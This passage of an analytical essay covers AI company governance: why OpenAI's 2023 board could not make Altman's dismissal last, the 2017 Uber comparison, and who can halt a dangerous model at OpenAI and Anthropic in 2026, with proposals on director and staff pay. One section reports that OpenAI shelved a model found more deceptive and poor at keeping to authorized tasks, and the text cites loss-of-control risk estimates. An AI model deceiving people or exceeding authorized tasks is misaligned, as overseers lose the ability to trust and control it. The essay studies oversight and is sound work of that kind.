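Murati later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her firsthand testimony makes the general complaint more credible than the memo alone did.

Altman denied it. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified. He attributed the episode to misunderstandings and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". Nadella suspected jealousy or poor communication and called the board's handling "amateur city". All these witnesses had something to protect. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Altman his reputation. Sutskever still owned billions of dollars of OpenAI shares and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

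No court has decided who was right about Altman's dismissal. In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose, and the dismissal came up only as evidence. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Michigan Public reported. The jurors did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

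Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and should not accept incomplete information from one. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume facts that OpenAI disputed. His general point is nonetheless ordinary law, and WilmerHale also accepted that the OpenAI board had the authority to act. The board's decision was unusual because it did not last.

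### If the directors had held shares

Sutskever's case is close to a test of whether a director with shares would have acted. In 2026, his $7 billion stake was about 0.8 percent of OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion. At the 2023 valuation of $86 billion, the same fraction would have been worth roughly $700 million. His actual stake in 2023 may have been worth a quite different amount, because new investment and OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 changed everyone's holdings. But he clearly had a fortune at risk, and he still urged the independent directors to dismiss Altman and cast the vote they needed. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity.

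He was also the first of the four to change his mind. He said he wanted to save OpenAI from destruction and called his reversal a "Hail Mary". A critic of mission-only boards could reply that his shares made the danger clearer to him than to the other three, who held out for another day. It is impossible to tell whether his shares were the reason, because he had also helped found OpenAI and was the only one of the four who worked there, so the people threatening to leave were his colleagues.

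If D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had each held 0.1 percent of the company, worth about $86 million at the price of the planned sale, they would have had a strong reason to wait at least until the sale closed. The dismissal needed all four votes, so it would have failed if any one of the three had hesitated. Giving the outside directors shares would probably have delayed the dismissal and might have prevented it. This fits the evidence from listed companies that boards rarely punish misconduct while results are good.

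The critics' other proposal, to let investors replace directors, would have worked faster. By the weekend, investors wanted Altman back and would have voted the board out. Under either proposal Altman would most likely have stayed chief executive, and he is chief executive now. The reforms would have spared OpenAI the five days of crisis but would not have given it a board that could remove Altman.

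### If the staff had held none

Stewart's interviews showed that a nonprofit's staff may also leave when its chief executive does. But the reaction at OpenAI was much stronger. Within four days, 97 percent of the workforce had threatened to leave, and the obvious difference is that OpenAI's employees held shares.

Unvested shares discouraged employees from leaving. But if Altman's dismissal made the shares nearly worthless, employees had little left to forfeit by leaving and much to gain by reversing the dismissal. An engineer with only a salary would have had less reason to care who ran the company, and could have waited to see whether Shear did the job well.

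Employees may also have signed for reasons other than money. Altman had led a very successful company, and the directors had told employees almost nothing about why they removed him. Signing also became easier as more colleagues signed. Only four people are known to have quit on the first day, while the rest threatened to leave and never had to.

No one has compared the employees who held valuable shares with recent recruits who did not, so the influence of money can't be measured directly. Nearly all employees signed the letter, so even people with few shares must have signed, which suggests that money was not the only reason. Without shares, the revolt would probably have been smaller and slower, though still serious if the senior researchers had joined it.

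Removing Microsoft's offer would probably have made more difference. Employees would then have had to find new jobs separately or wait while Altman raised money for a new company, and during those weeks some would have accepted Shear as CEO. Toner's testimony supports this, since she described the offer as what made their threat to leave credible. Microsoft had a commercial interest in keeping the team together, but its offer depended more on its wealth and its rights to OpenAI's technology than on its 49 percent interest. A rival with no stake in OpenAI could have made a similar offer.

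### If the board had prepared

WilmerHale criticized the way the board carried out its decision. The directors acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no advance notice, did not conduct a full inquiry, and gave Altman no chance to respond. They did not foresee that their actions would destabilize the company. Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

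Secrecy had a purpose, though. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. Warning Microsoft carried the same risk, because Nadella might have told Altman instead of agreeing to stay neutral. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and would have had good reason to prevent the dismissal.

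Gathering better evidence would have carried less risk. The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, and Sutskever knew of no effort to interview them. A three-month inquiry like WilmerHale's would have been hard to keep secret, but a few interviews might have taken only days. They would have given the board examples to offer the staff and Nadella, who said he could not get a straight answer. Instead, the board's case rested heavily on Sutskever and Murati, and by Monday Sutskever had publicly disowned the decision.

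The choice of successor also went wrong. The board expected a "seamless transition" to Murati, with some reason, since she had supplied the evidence against Altman and Sutskever had talked with her "for a long time" about removing him. But she lasted three days, and her replacement, Shear, was an outsider who had no time to win anyone over. A successor whom senior researchers had already agreed to work for would have given employees an alternative to Microsoft.

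If the directors had waited a month, the share sale could have closed. That would have removed the most immediate threat to employees' money, although employees would still have held most of their shares and cared about their value. The directors may have feared that new members would join in the meantime and end the majority they had finally obtained.

If the board had prepared, it might have had roughly an even chance of making Altman's dismissal last. This is a guess, because his popularity and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft would have remained. But the board's inexperience, haste and weak evidence had all hurt its chances.

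### Uber in 2017

In 2017, investors with money at risk forced out a founder of Uber, the ride-hailing company, as chief executive. Early that year a former engineer published an account of sexual harassment there, and Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its culture. In June the board adopted all of Holder's recommendations, and the founder, Travis Kalanick, took leave. A week later five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, sent a letter demanding that Kalanick resign, and he did.

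OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to remove Sam Altman, but he returned as CEO. The investors who forced Travis Kalanick out of Uber held about 40 percent of the votes, so they could not simply vote him out. More than 1,000 Uber employees, fewer than one in ten, signed a petition for his return, but he did not get his job back.

Staff shareholdings are not enough to reverse a dismissal, since Uber's employees held shares too and Kalanick did not return as chief executive. Many people at Uber thought he was hurting the company, and months of scandal and a published set of recommendations had prepared them for his departure. The investors who had the most to lose wanted him gone, and nobody offered to hire the whole workforce. At OpenAI, investors and employees thought the company's value depended on keeping Altman, and they learned of the board's doubts on the day it dismissed him.

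Uber had no successor ready, and a committee of executives ran the company for two months until Dara Khosrowshahi took over. So a board can manage without a successor ready if staff and investors accept that the old chief executive had to leave.

The investors' financial stakes did not prevent open conflict at Uber either. In August 2017 Benchmark sued Kalanick over his power to fill three board seats, and in September he filled two of them without consulting the other directors. The fight ended only when the Japanese investor SoftBank bought into Uber at a valuation of about $48 billion, roughly 30 percent below the previous one. Uber's open conflict lasted longer than OpenAI's crisis, which ended after five days.

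Uber is a single case, and it is well known partly because the investors succeeded in removing the founder, so it cannot show how often investors succeed. It is also a poor guide to removing a chief executive whose company is doing well for its owners. Benchmark wanted to protect the value of its shares, which Kalanick's conduct threatened. OpenAI's directors believed that their chief executive was bad for the mission while the share price was rising, so a board like Uber's would probably have had no investors demanding that he leave.

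## Who can stop OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since changed the rules on who controls them. If tests at one of these companies suggest that a new model is dangerous and the chief executive wants to release it anyway, whether anyone can stop the release depends on who hears about the tests, who has the authority to order a halt, who can reverse that order, and who can lose their job over it.

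### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have challenged its plan to reorganize. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted their conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to protect the charity's assets and make safety a priority.

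The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent of the shares, worth about $220 billion at the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, secured these terms:

- The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
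- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

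On safety questions, OpenAI's rule about ignoring shareholders replaces the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. Anthropic's directors still have that duty, so an OpenAI director who votes for a halt faces less legal risk from shareholders than an Anthropic director would.

The rule doesn't make anyone cautious, though. A director may sincerely believe that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones, and that an early release therefore serves the mission. A director could also treat the timing of a release as a commercial question, which the rule doesn't cover.

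### A dangerous model at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If they approve the release, the Safety and Security Committee can still halt it.

The committee has to learn of a danger before it can act. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, it promised that company leaders would brief the members on safety tests of major models. The chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, can also observe the company's board meetings. Most of what he hears in both settings comes from executives, on whom the 2023 board also relied. A safety researcher who reported directly to the committee would give it another source of information.

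The agreements also let the committee halt a model's release, but they don't mention halting its training or its use inside the company. The committee could argue that its power to require safeguards covers a pause in training, but OpenAI could dispute that, and training would continue while they argued.

Some of the worst outcomes could come before any release. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that if AI systems can do all of AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in almost a decade. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. He called these numbers a statement of his own beliefs and did not claim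 to have a precise model. Research by AI happens inside the company, so a committee that could only block releases might be unable to act until it was too late.

#### Two boards with mostly the same people

If the committee halts a release, the Foundation's full board is the body most likely to overrule it. A board normally chooses its committees' members, so the Foundation's directors could change this committee's members. Investors have no vote on any of these decisions.

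When OpenAI reorganized, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano became another such director in September 2026, about a month before Delaware's deadline for having two, and he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The committee's other three members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, the former general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, who all joined both boards. If those three are still members and the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need at least one of them to vote for a halt.

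The OpenAI Foundation formally has the power that the Novo Nordisk Foundation used against Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, but most of the people it would have to remove are its own directors. On Hansmann and Thomsen's six-point scale of managerial distance, the OpenAI Foundation gets one point for having outside shareholders and another for its general charitable purpose, but none for separate boards or a stock market listing.

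Aprill thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but she worries about directors who sit on both boards, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation's wealth adds to the problem. If a halt reduced the company's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $22 billion that it could have spent on good causes. Even a director with no shares could see that loss as harm to the mission.

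OpenAI would reply that Kolter and Christiano are there to counter this worry. Christiano also makes it more likely that somebody in the room will understand the technical evidence and push for a halt. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results." He also thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

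Altman could lose his job over such a dispute, because the company's board can dismiss him and the Foundation can replace that board. But he is a director of both, and his colleagues know that most of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 lost their seats. The staff still own shares, and another company could offer to hire them, as Microsoft did then.

The attorneys general are the only outsiders with a formal say, since they could go to court if OpenAI broke its promises. They could also agree to weaken the terms of the agreement. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to modify it if the structure made it hard for the company to list its shares at a good price.

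### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

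Jain's explanation suggests that management made the decision under its own rules. It's unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee pushed for it, approved it or only heard about it. Christiano had announced less than three weeks earlier that he was joining, so he had little time to influence the outcome.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its tests, at least when the delay is short (the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November). It is little evidence about the harder case, in which Altman wants to release a model and the committee doesn't. Executives may also have stopped the release partly because they expected the committee to object, but an outsider could not tell whether they would have stopped it anyway.

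Aprill pointed out that companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much, so it is hard to know how well they are governed. The public record would look much the same whether a committee had rejected one model in five or none.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic had to disclose more because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, the company described five classes of stock and acknowledged that the structure was "novel."

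| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and others, including the founders | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company that belongs to seven founders, which holds the only share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
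| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The Trust chooses four directors. The founders control the general vote, so they choose the other three and decide shareholder proposals. Public shareholders choose no directors, however many shares Anthropic issues.

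The Trust is a small body whose purpose is to keep Anthropic to its mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they work under mission-only incentives, unlike the founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them about $4 billion each, and they could give away 98 percent without losing their say over the Class F share.

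Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of the seven can control it. If there is no majority, the Class F vote follows the split in the Class A votes. A serious quarrel among the founders about the mission would therefore let the Class A shareholders, most of whom bought their shares to make money, choose three directors. The Class F share disappears after the founders' company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

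Anthropic wrote that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes what happens after they are gone. The board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at one meeting. The Trust would keep its four seats, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run the company after that.

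### The Trust's bare majority

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, but it can freely choose only three, one short of a majority. The fourth seat needs an additional approval, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

The Trust can also lose its board majority when a director leaves. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, this happened in 2026. On April 14, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up most of its board. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on May 22, which left three Trust appointees and three other directors and ended the majority after 38 days.

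According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust still had not filled the seat in early October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke any tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had voted to halt a model that summer and the others had opposed them, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote on his own company's model. The trustees could have prevented this by appointing somebody. Their main job is to fill four seats, and it is hard to see a good reason for leaving one empty for more than four months.

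The board is also the trustees' only way to give orders. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company and choose directors but cannot halt a model themselves.

### A dangerous model at Anthropic

Staff and managers at Anthropic would learn of a danger first, as they would at OpenAI. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills, although loops inferred this in Liddell's case. Reed Hastings, who cofounded Netflix, is the lead independent director. All three have run large organizations, but none is an AI researcher, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff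 to explain the evidence.

The earlier charter also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Loops presumes that this notice was meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors. The notice would have been useful if Anthropic had planned to hand a model to another company, but an ordinary product launch is not such a transfer.

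It is less clear who makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen an explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board. But Delaware law gives a corporation's directors authority over its business, so a majority of the board could still order Anthropic to halt a model's release, training or internal use. That makes the board's power broader than the one the attorneys general spelled out for OpenAI's committee.

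With all seven seats full and the three founder-elected directors opposed, a halt needs the votes of all four of the Trust's directors. If each had an 80 percent chance of supporting it and they decided independently, the chance that all four would agree is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Directors who discuss the same evidence tend to reach the same view, so the real chance would be higher, but one doubtful Trust director would still be enough to defeat the halt. A halt would be easier to pass if a founder-elected director was also worried.

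The trustees could replace a Trust-elected director who refused to support a halt. The founders and investors cannot remove the Trust's directors through the general vote, so as long as the Trust keeps its powers, a director who votes against Dario Amodei is safer from removal than the directors of Ben & Jerry's turned out to be.

### One of the first five trustees remains

The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who gets advance notice of new trustees but has no vote on them. A listed company would usually need an independent committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of its board, so an executive can serve.

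Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described a body of five "financially disinterested members." The first five were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zachary Robinson, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism; and Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Only Shah, the chair, is still a member.

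The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, an economist and former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. One seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, joined in January 2026 and had left by October.

That makes at least five departures in about three years. The Trust has never had more than five seats, so trustees left at a rate of at least 32 percent a year, compared with about 11 percent for directors of the larger foundation-owned companies in Denmark. The Trust probably does lose people faster than those Danish boards, but with so few departures, a 95 percent confidence interval for its rate runs from about 10 to 75 percent.

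This high turnover doesn't seem to come from open conflict. Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's work on policy, and Christiano left for a government job in AI safety. When Robinson's service ended, he told Anthropic that he continued to admire the commitment of its leaders and trustees. Trustees also serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, so each has a natural moment to leave every year. But people who stay for a year or two have little time to learn how the company works, and its executives can more easily outlast them.

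The departures also changed what the trustees know. Anthropic says in the prospectus that they have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of AI less well. He added that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Mowshowitz, a frequent commentator on AI, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

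Trustees choose directors and do not test models, so they may not all need technical training, but they do need to recognize which candidates would stand up to a founder on a technical question. Christiano could judge that better than most people, and he now does so for Anthropic's main competitor.

### Who can end the Trust

Anthropic has always had a removal clause. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the Trust wrote that a supermajority of stockholders would act as a safeguard, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. They expected the company to need a firmer commitment as its technology grew more powerful, and called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment."

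Critics complained that outsiders could not check the Trust's terms. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Loops examined the company's charter in October 2026 and found no provision for overriding the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. Loops concluded that the removal clause must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

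Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus later that month (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

That would change who benefits from the clause. Fried and Reiter liked Anthropic's arrangement because a large majority of investors could end the guardians' powers. But outside investors now have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they could not reach any supermajority without the founders. Amazon and Google held 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock after the listing, but none of those shares has a general vote. The clause now mainly lets insiders check the trustees.

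Anthropic employees receive no money from their Class E shares, but many also own ordinary shares or expect to, so they have a financial stake in the outcome. They could help defeat the trustees by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

This makes a staff revolt less destructive, and it might also help the trustees. If the founders wanted to end the Trust because of a halt, they would have to persuade employees, many of whom joined because they worried about AI. A majority of employees who believed the warning could refuse, and the founders' 50.1 percent would not be enough to override that refusal.

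Whether the staff would refuse depends on who still works at Anthropic. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares. That rule is sensible because it keeps a rival's staff from having a say in Anthropic's governance, but it also means that a safety faction that left to start its own AI company would lose its votes just when the trustees needed them.

Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." It also says that if the Trust's share somehow reached people with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. However, those provisions would leave directors to balance the mission against profit, and nobody would be choosing directors for the sake of the mission.

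### The investors' other kinds of power

Anthropic's suppliers could pressure the company without votes, as Microsoft did to OpenAI in 2023 with its job offer. Seven companies bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner notes that their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, though there is no evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

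Google can tie part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and about $10 billion of its financing was still available after the listing, subject to conditions. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, as rent for equipment. A halt that cut Anthropic's revenue could make the Google money harder to get, and Anthropic would still owe rent on any chips the halt left idle.

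Anthropic could afford to wait for a while. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, enough to pay the $70.7 billion or so of contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September 30 and have about $46 billion left. That excludes revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and halting one model would not end sales of the others. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, so it could not afford to stop growing for years.

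Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting automated AI improvement at the center of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He adds that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. If he is right, a director who wanted to halt automated AI improvement would be opposing the core of the plan that investors had just funded.

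### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who do too much applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Investors cannot remove the Foundation's directors, a small committee can halt a release that meets the company's own thresholds, and the Foundation can replace the entire company board. A determined majority that took over the Foundation could do great damage before an attorney general intervened. Fortune reported in June that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic the better model for this reason, though they did not think it had solved the underlying tension.

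That danger is currently small at OpenAI, because most of the people who hold these powers also sit on the board they would be using them against. The bigger risk is that they will do too little. The committee's authority is clear, but it is strongest over releases, and the committee depends on executives for information and answers to a board that includes Altman. An independent majority on the Foundation's board would reduce this risk, but it would also make the powers that worry Fried and Reiter more likely to be used.

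At Anthropic, the risk of the trustees doing too much is even smaller than at OpenAI, and the risk of them doing too little is larger. They cannot order a halt, they need another party's approval for their fourth director, and the founders and employees can apparently overrule them. Frazier called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He observed that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission, or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

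Anthropic's defenders can reply that the founders are a safeguard. They left OpenAI over safety, and they now have enough votes to ignore investors who object to delaying a model. This is an advantage over an ordinary company, where shareholders could replace a chief executive who held back a profitable model. The founders could also misuse this freedom by taking an expensive stand that harms the company, and investors could not stop them. Their own shares give them a reason to avoid this.

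But the same arrangement leaves little protection if the founders are wrong about a model. Anthropic can easily halt a model against its investors' wishes, but halting one against the founders' wishes would require four directors to stay united, a Trust with all its seats filled, and employees who refused to help end the Trust.

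## Design choices for a board that may have to stop development

A company that wants its board to be able to stop a dangerous model against the founders' wishes needs to decide who appoints the directors, how to pay them, what the staff stand to lose in a halt, who tells the board about dangers, and what the board can do short of dismissing someone. Researchers have studied directors' pay closely. For most of the other choices, the evidence comes from a few cases or from other fields, such as banking and medicine.

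### Directors' pay

People who want directors to have a financial stake usually mean shares or stock options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets now. Suppose a director has an option to buy at $100, today's price, and the board must vote on a launch that is equally likely to move the price to $130 or to $50. A shareholder would lose $10 per share on average. The director would gain $30 if the launch succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, an average gain of $15, and so has a reason to vote for a launch that loses shareholders money on average.

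In *A Dual Agency View of Board Compensation*, Deutsch, Keil and Laamanen (2011) studied S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2006. Companies took more risk when they gave options to the chief executive or the outside directors, and directors' options had a significantly stronger effect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Increase a Company's Risk Taking* describes an earlier version of the study, which measured risk mainly by how much a company's share price swung relative to the market. Directors held about $100,000 of options on average and chief executives more than $3.5 million, so fairly small grants to directors seem to matter, possibly because outside directors don't depend on the company for a living.

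When the chief executive already had many stock options, giving directors options too reduced risk taking. One explanation is that directors and executives formed separate groups that favored different risks, then settled on a cautious compromise. This is only a guess, but it would count against the view that a financial stake makes a board agree.

An ordinary company's closest equivalent to a safety committee is its audit committee, whose members are supposed to object when the accounts look wrong. *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (2008) compared 153 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 153 that did not. Companies that gave audit committee members stock options were more likely to need corrections, even when the options were long-term, which the researchers had expected to help.

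Stock options are also associated with product safety problems. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports a University of Notre Dame study of 386 chief executives of companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The larger the share of their pay that came as options, the more likely a product recall was in the following year. There was almost no such link among founders, so the finding may apply less to Sam Altman or Dario Amodei than to a hired successor.

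Banks show a similar pattern. The legal scholar John Armour writes that the banks with the most "pro-shareholder" boards took the most risks before the 2008 financial crisis and lost the most during it. IMF (2014) found that banks took less risk when their directors were independent of management and when pay depended more on longer-term performance.

None of this proves that options cause recklessness, because a board that wants to take risks may choose to pay in options. Ordinary shares also have a less one-sided payoff than options, since their owners lose money when the price falls. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, and a dangerous AI model could do far more damage than that to people who own no shares. Halting development, on the other hand, lowers the share price immediately.

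A fixed fee avoids these problems and can still be cut. In *Paying for Failure*, Dasgupta, Shao and Xia (2025) found that listed companies cut the pay of their whole board after major environmental breaches, and that their toxic emissions then fell relative to those of similar companies. After financial misstatements, only the directors on the responsible committees earned less. However, boards set their own pay, and Dasgupta and colleagues think they cut it partly to avoid lawsuits and hostile votes from shareholders. A self-perpetuating board has less reason to fear these, so someone else would have to cut its pay. The cut would also come after the failure, which is too late if the failure is a catastrophe.

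Paying directors nothing keeps them free of conflicts but limits how much work a company can ask of them. Kress (2017) argues in *Board to Death* that directors of the largest American financial institutions are too busy to do the job well, since most sit on at least one other board and many have full-time executive jobs. A director who may have to judge a model's safety within days needs a fee large enough to replace the income from other work. But a large fee gives the director a reason to keep the seat, so a single long, nonrenewable term would be safer than the one-year renewable terms that Anthropic's trustees serve.

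### Staff shares and what a halt costs the staff

Directors' pay matters less if the staff can reverse the directors' decisions, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) calls employees and suppliers with large shareholdings "superstakeholders", because they want profit as much as any investor and can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees who earn only a salary usually prefer caution, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds, but shares give them a reason to gamble.

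One remedy in the chapter is to grant shares whose number depends on safety. Companies already use performance share units, which typically deliver more or fewer shares after three years depending on results. An AI company could deliver fewer if it had accidents. But whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay, and some dangers would appear only after the three years were up. The chapter also cites research showing that companies set environmental and social targets so low that executives nearly always meet them, and it recommends an outside referee. Even with a good referee, staff who earn more in a year without accidents would have a reason not to report one.

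Another remedy is to pay staff and suppliers in cash and raise the money through bonds. One kind of bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another kind would convert into shares if the company abandoned its mission, reducing existing shareholders' stakes. The main objection in the chapter is that few investors would buy these bonds. The chapter also assumes that AI companies are private startups with little cash, which is no longer true of Anthropic. That company could pay more in cash, but it would still have to compete with rivals that offer shares.

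A company could also keep paying in shares and compensate employees if the price falls during a halt, an option that *Amoral Drift* does not discuss. Suppose an engineer has $1 million of shares vesting this year and a halt cuts the price by 30 percent. The company would pay the $300,000 difference in cash if the engineer stayed. A rival would then have to offer more than $1 million, rather than $700,000, to hire the engineer away. Doing this for 5,000 employees with the same holding would cost $1.5 billion.

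The company would have to set aside money for protected pay in advance, where later management couldn't reach it, because it might struggle to raise the money during a halt. Engineers who will lose nothing when the board stops a model also have less reason to build one that won't need stopping, so the company might cover only 70 or 80 percent of their loss. Protected pay would not win over employees who think the board is wrong or are loyal to the chief executive.

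Nobody appears to have tried this in an AI company, so its effect is unknown. It is still the most direct response to the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board, and it does not require giving directors a stake or investors a vote.

### Independent information

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A committee that hears only a conclusion like this cannot tell whether the tests were thorough or whether a slightly different test would have given a different answer. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who can halt development depend mostly on executives and staff for information about the tests.

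The IMF's finding on independent directors suggests that distance from management is useful, but outsiders usually know less and, as Kress argues, have little time. A safety committee could make up for this by hiring a few technical staff of its own. They would need access to models during training and to internal incident reports, and the company's safety researchers would need a way to reach them without going through a manager. Outside evaluators could report to the committee before reporting to the chief executive.

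This would be expensive, and more people would know the company's secrets. The committee would also struggle to recruit, because it would have to pay cash to people who could earn valuable shares elsewhere in the company. If its staff expected to move into product teams later, they might soften their reports. Executives could fairly complain about slower decisions, although the committee would have better grounds for approving a model that looked dangerous but wasn't.

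### From delay to dismissal

A board with only drastic powers will either do nothing or start a crisis. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could renew a license or refuse to, and OpenAI's 2023 board went straight to dismissing the chief executive. The table lists milder steps a board could take first.

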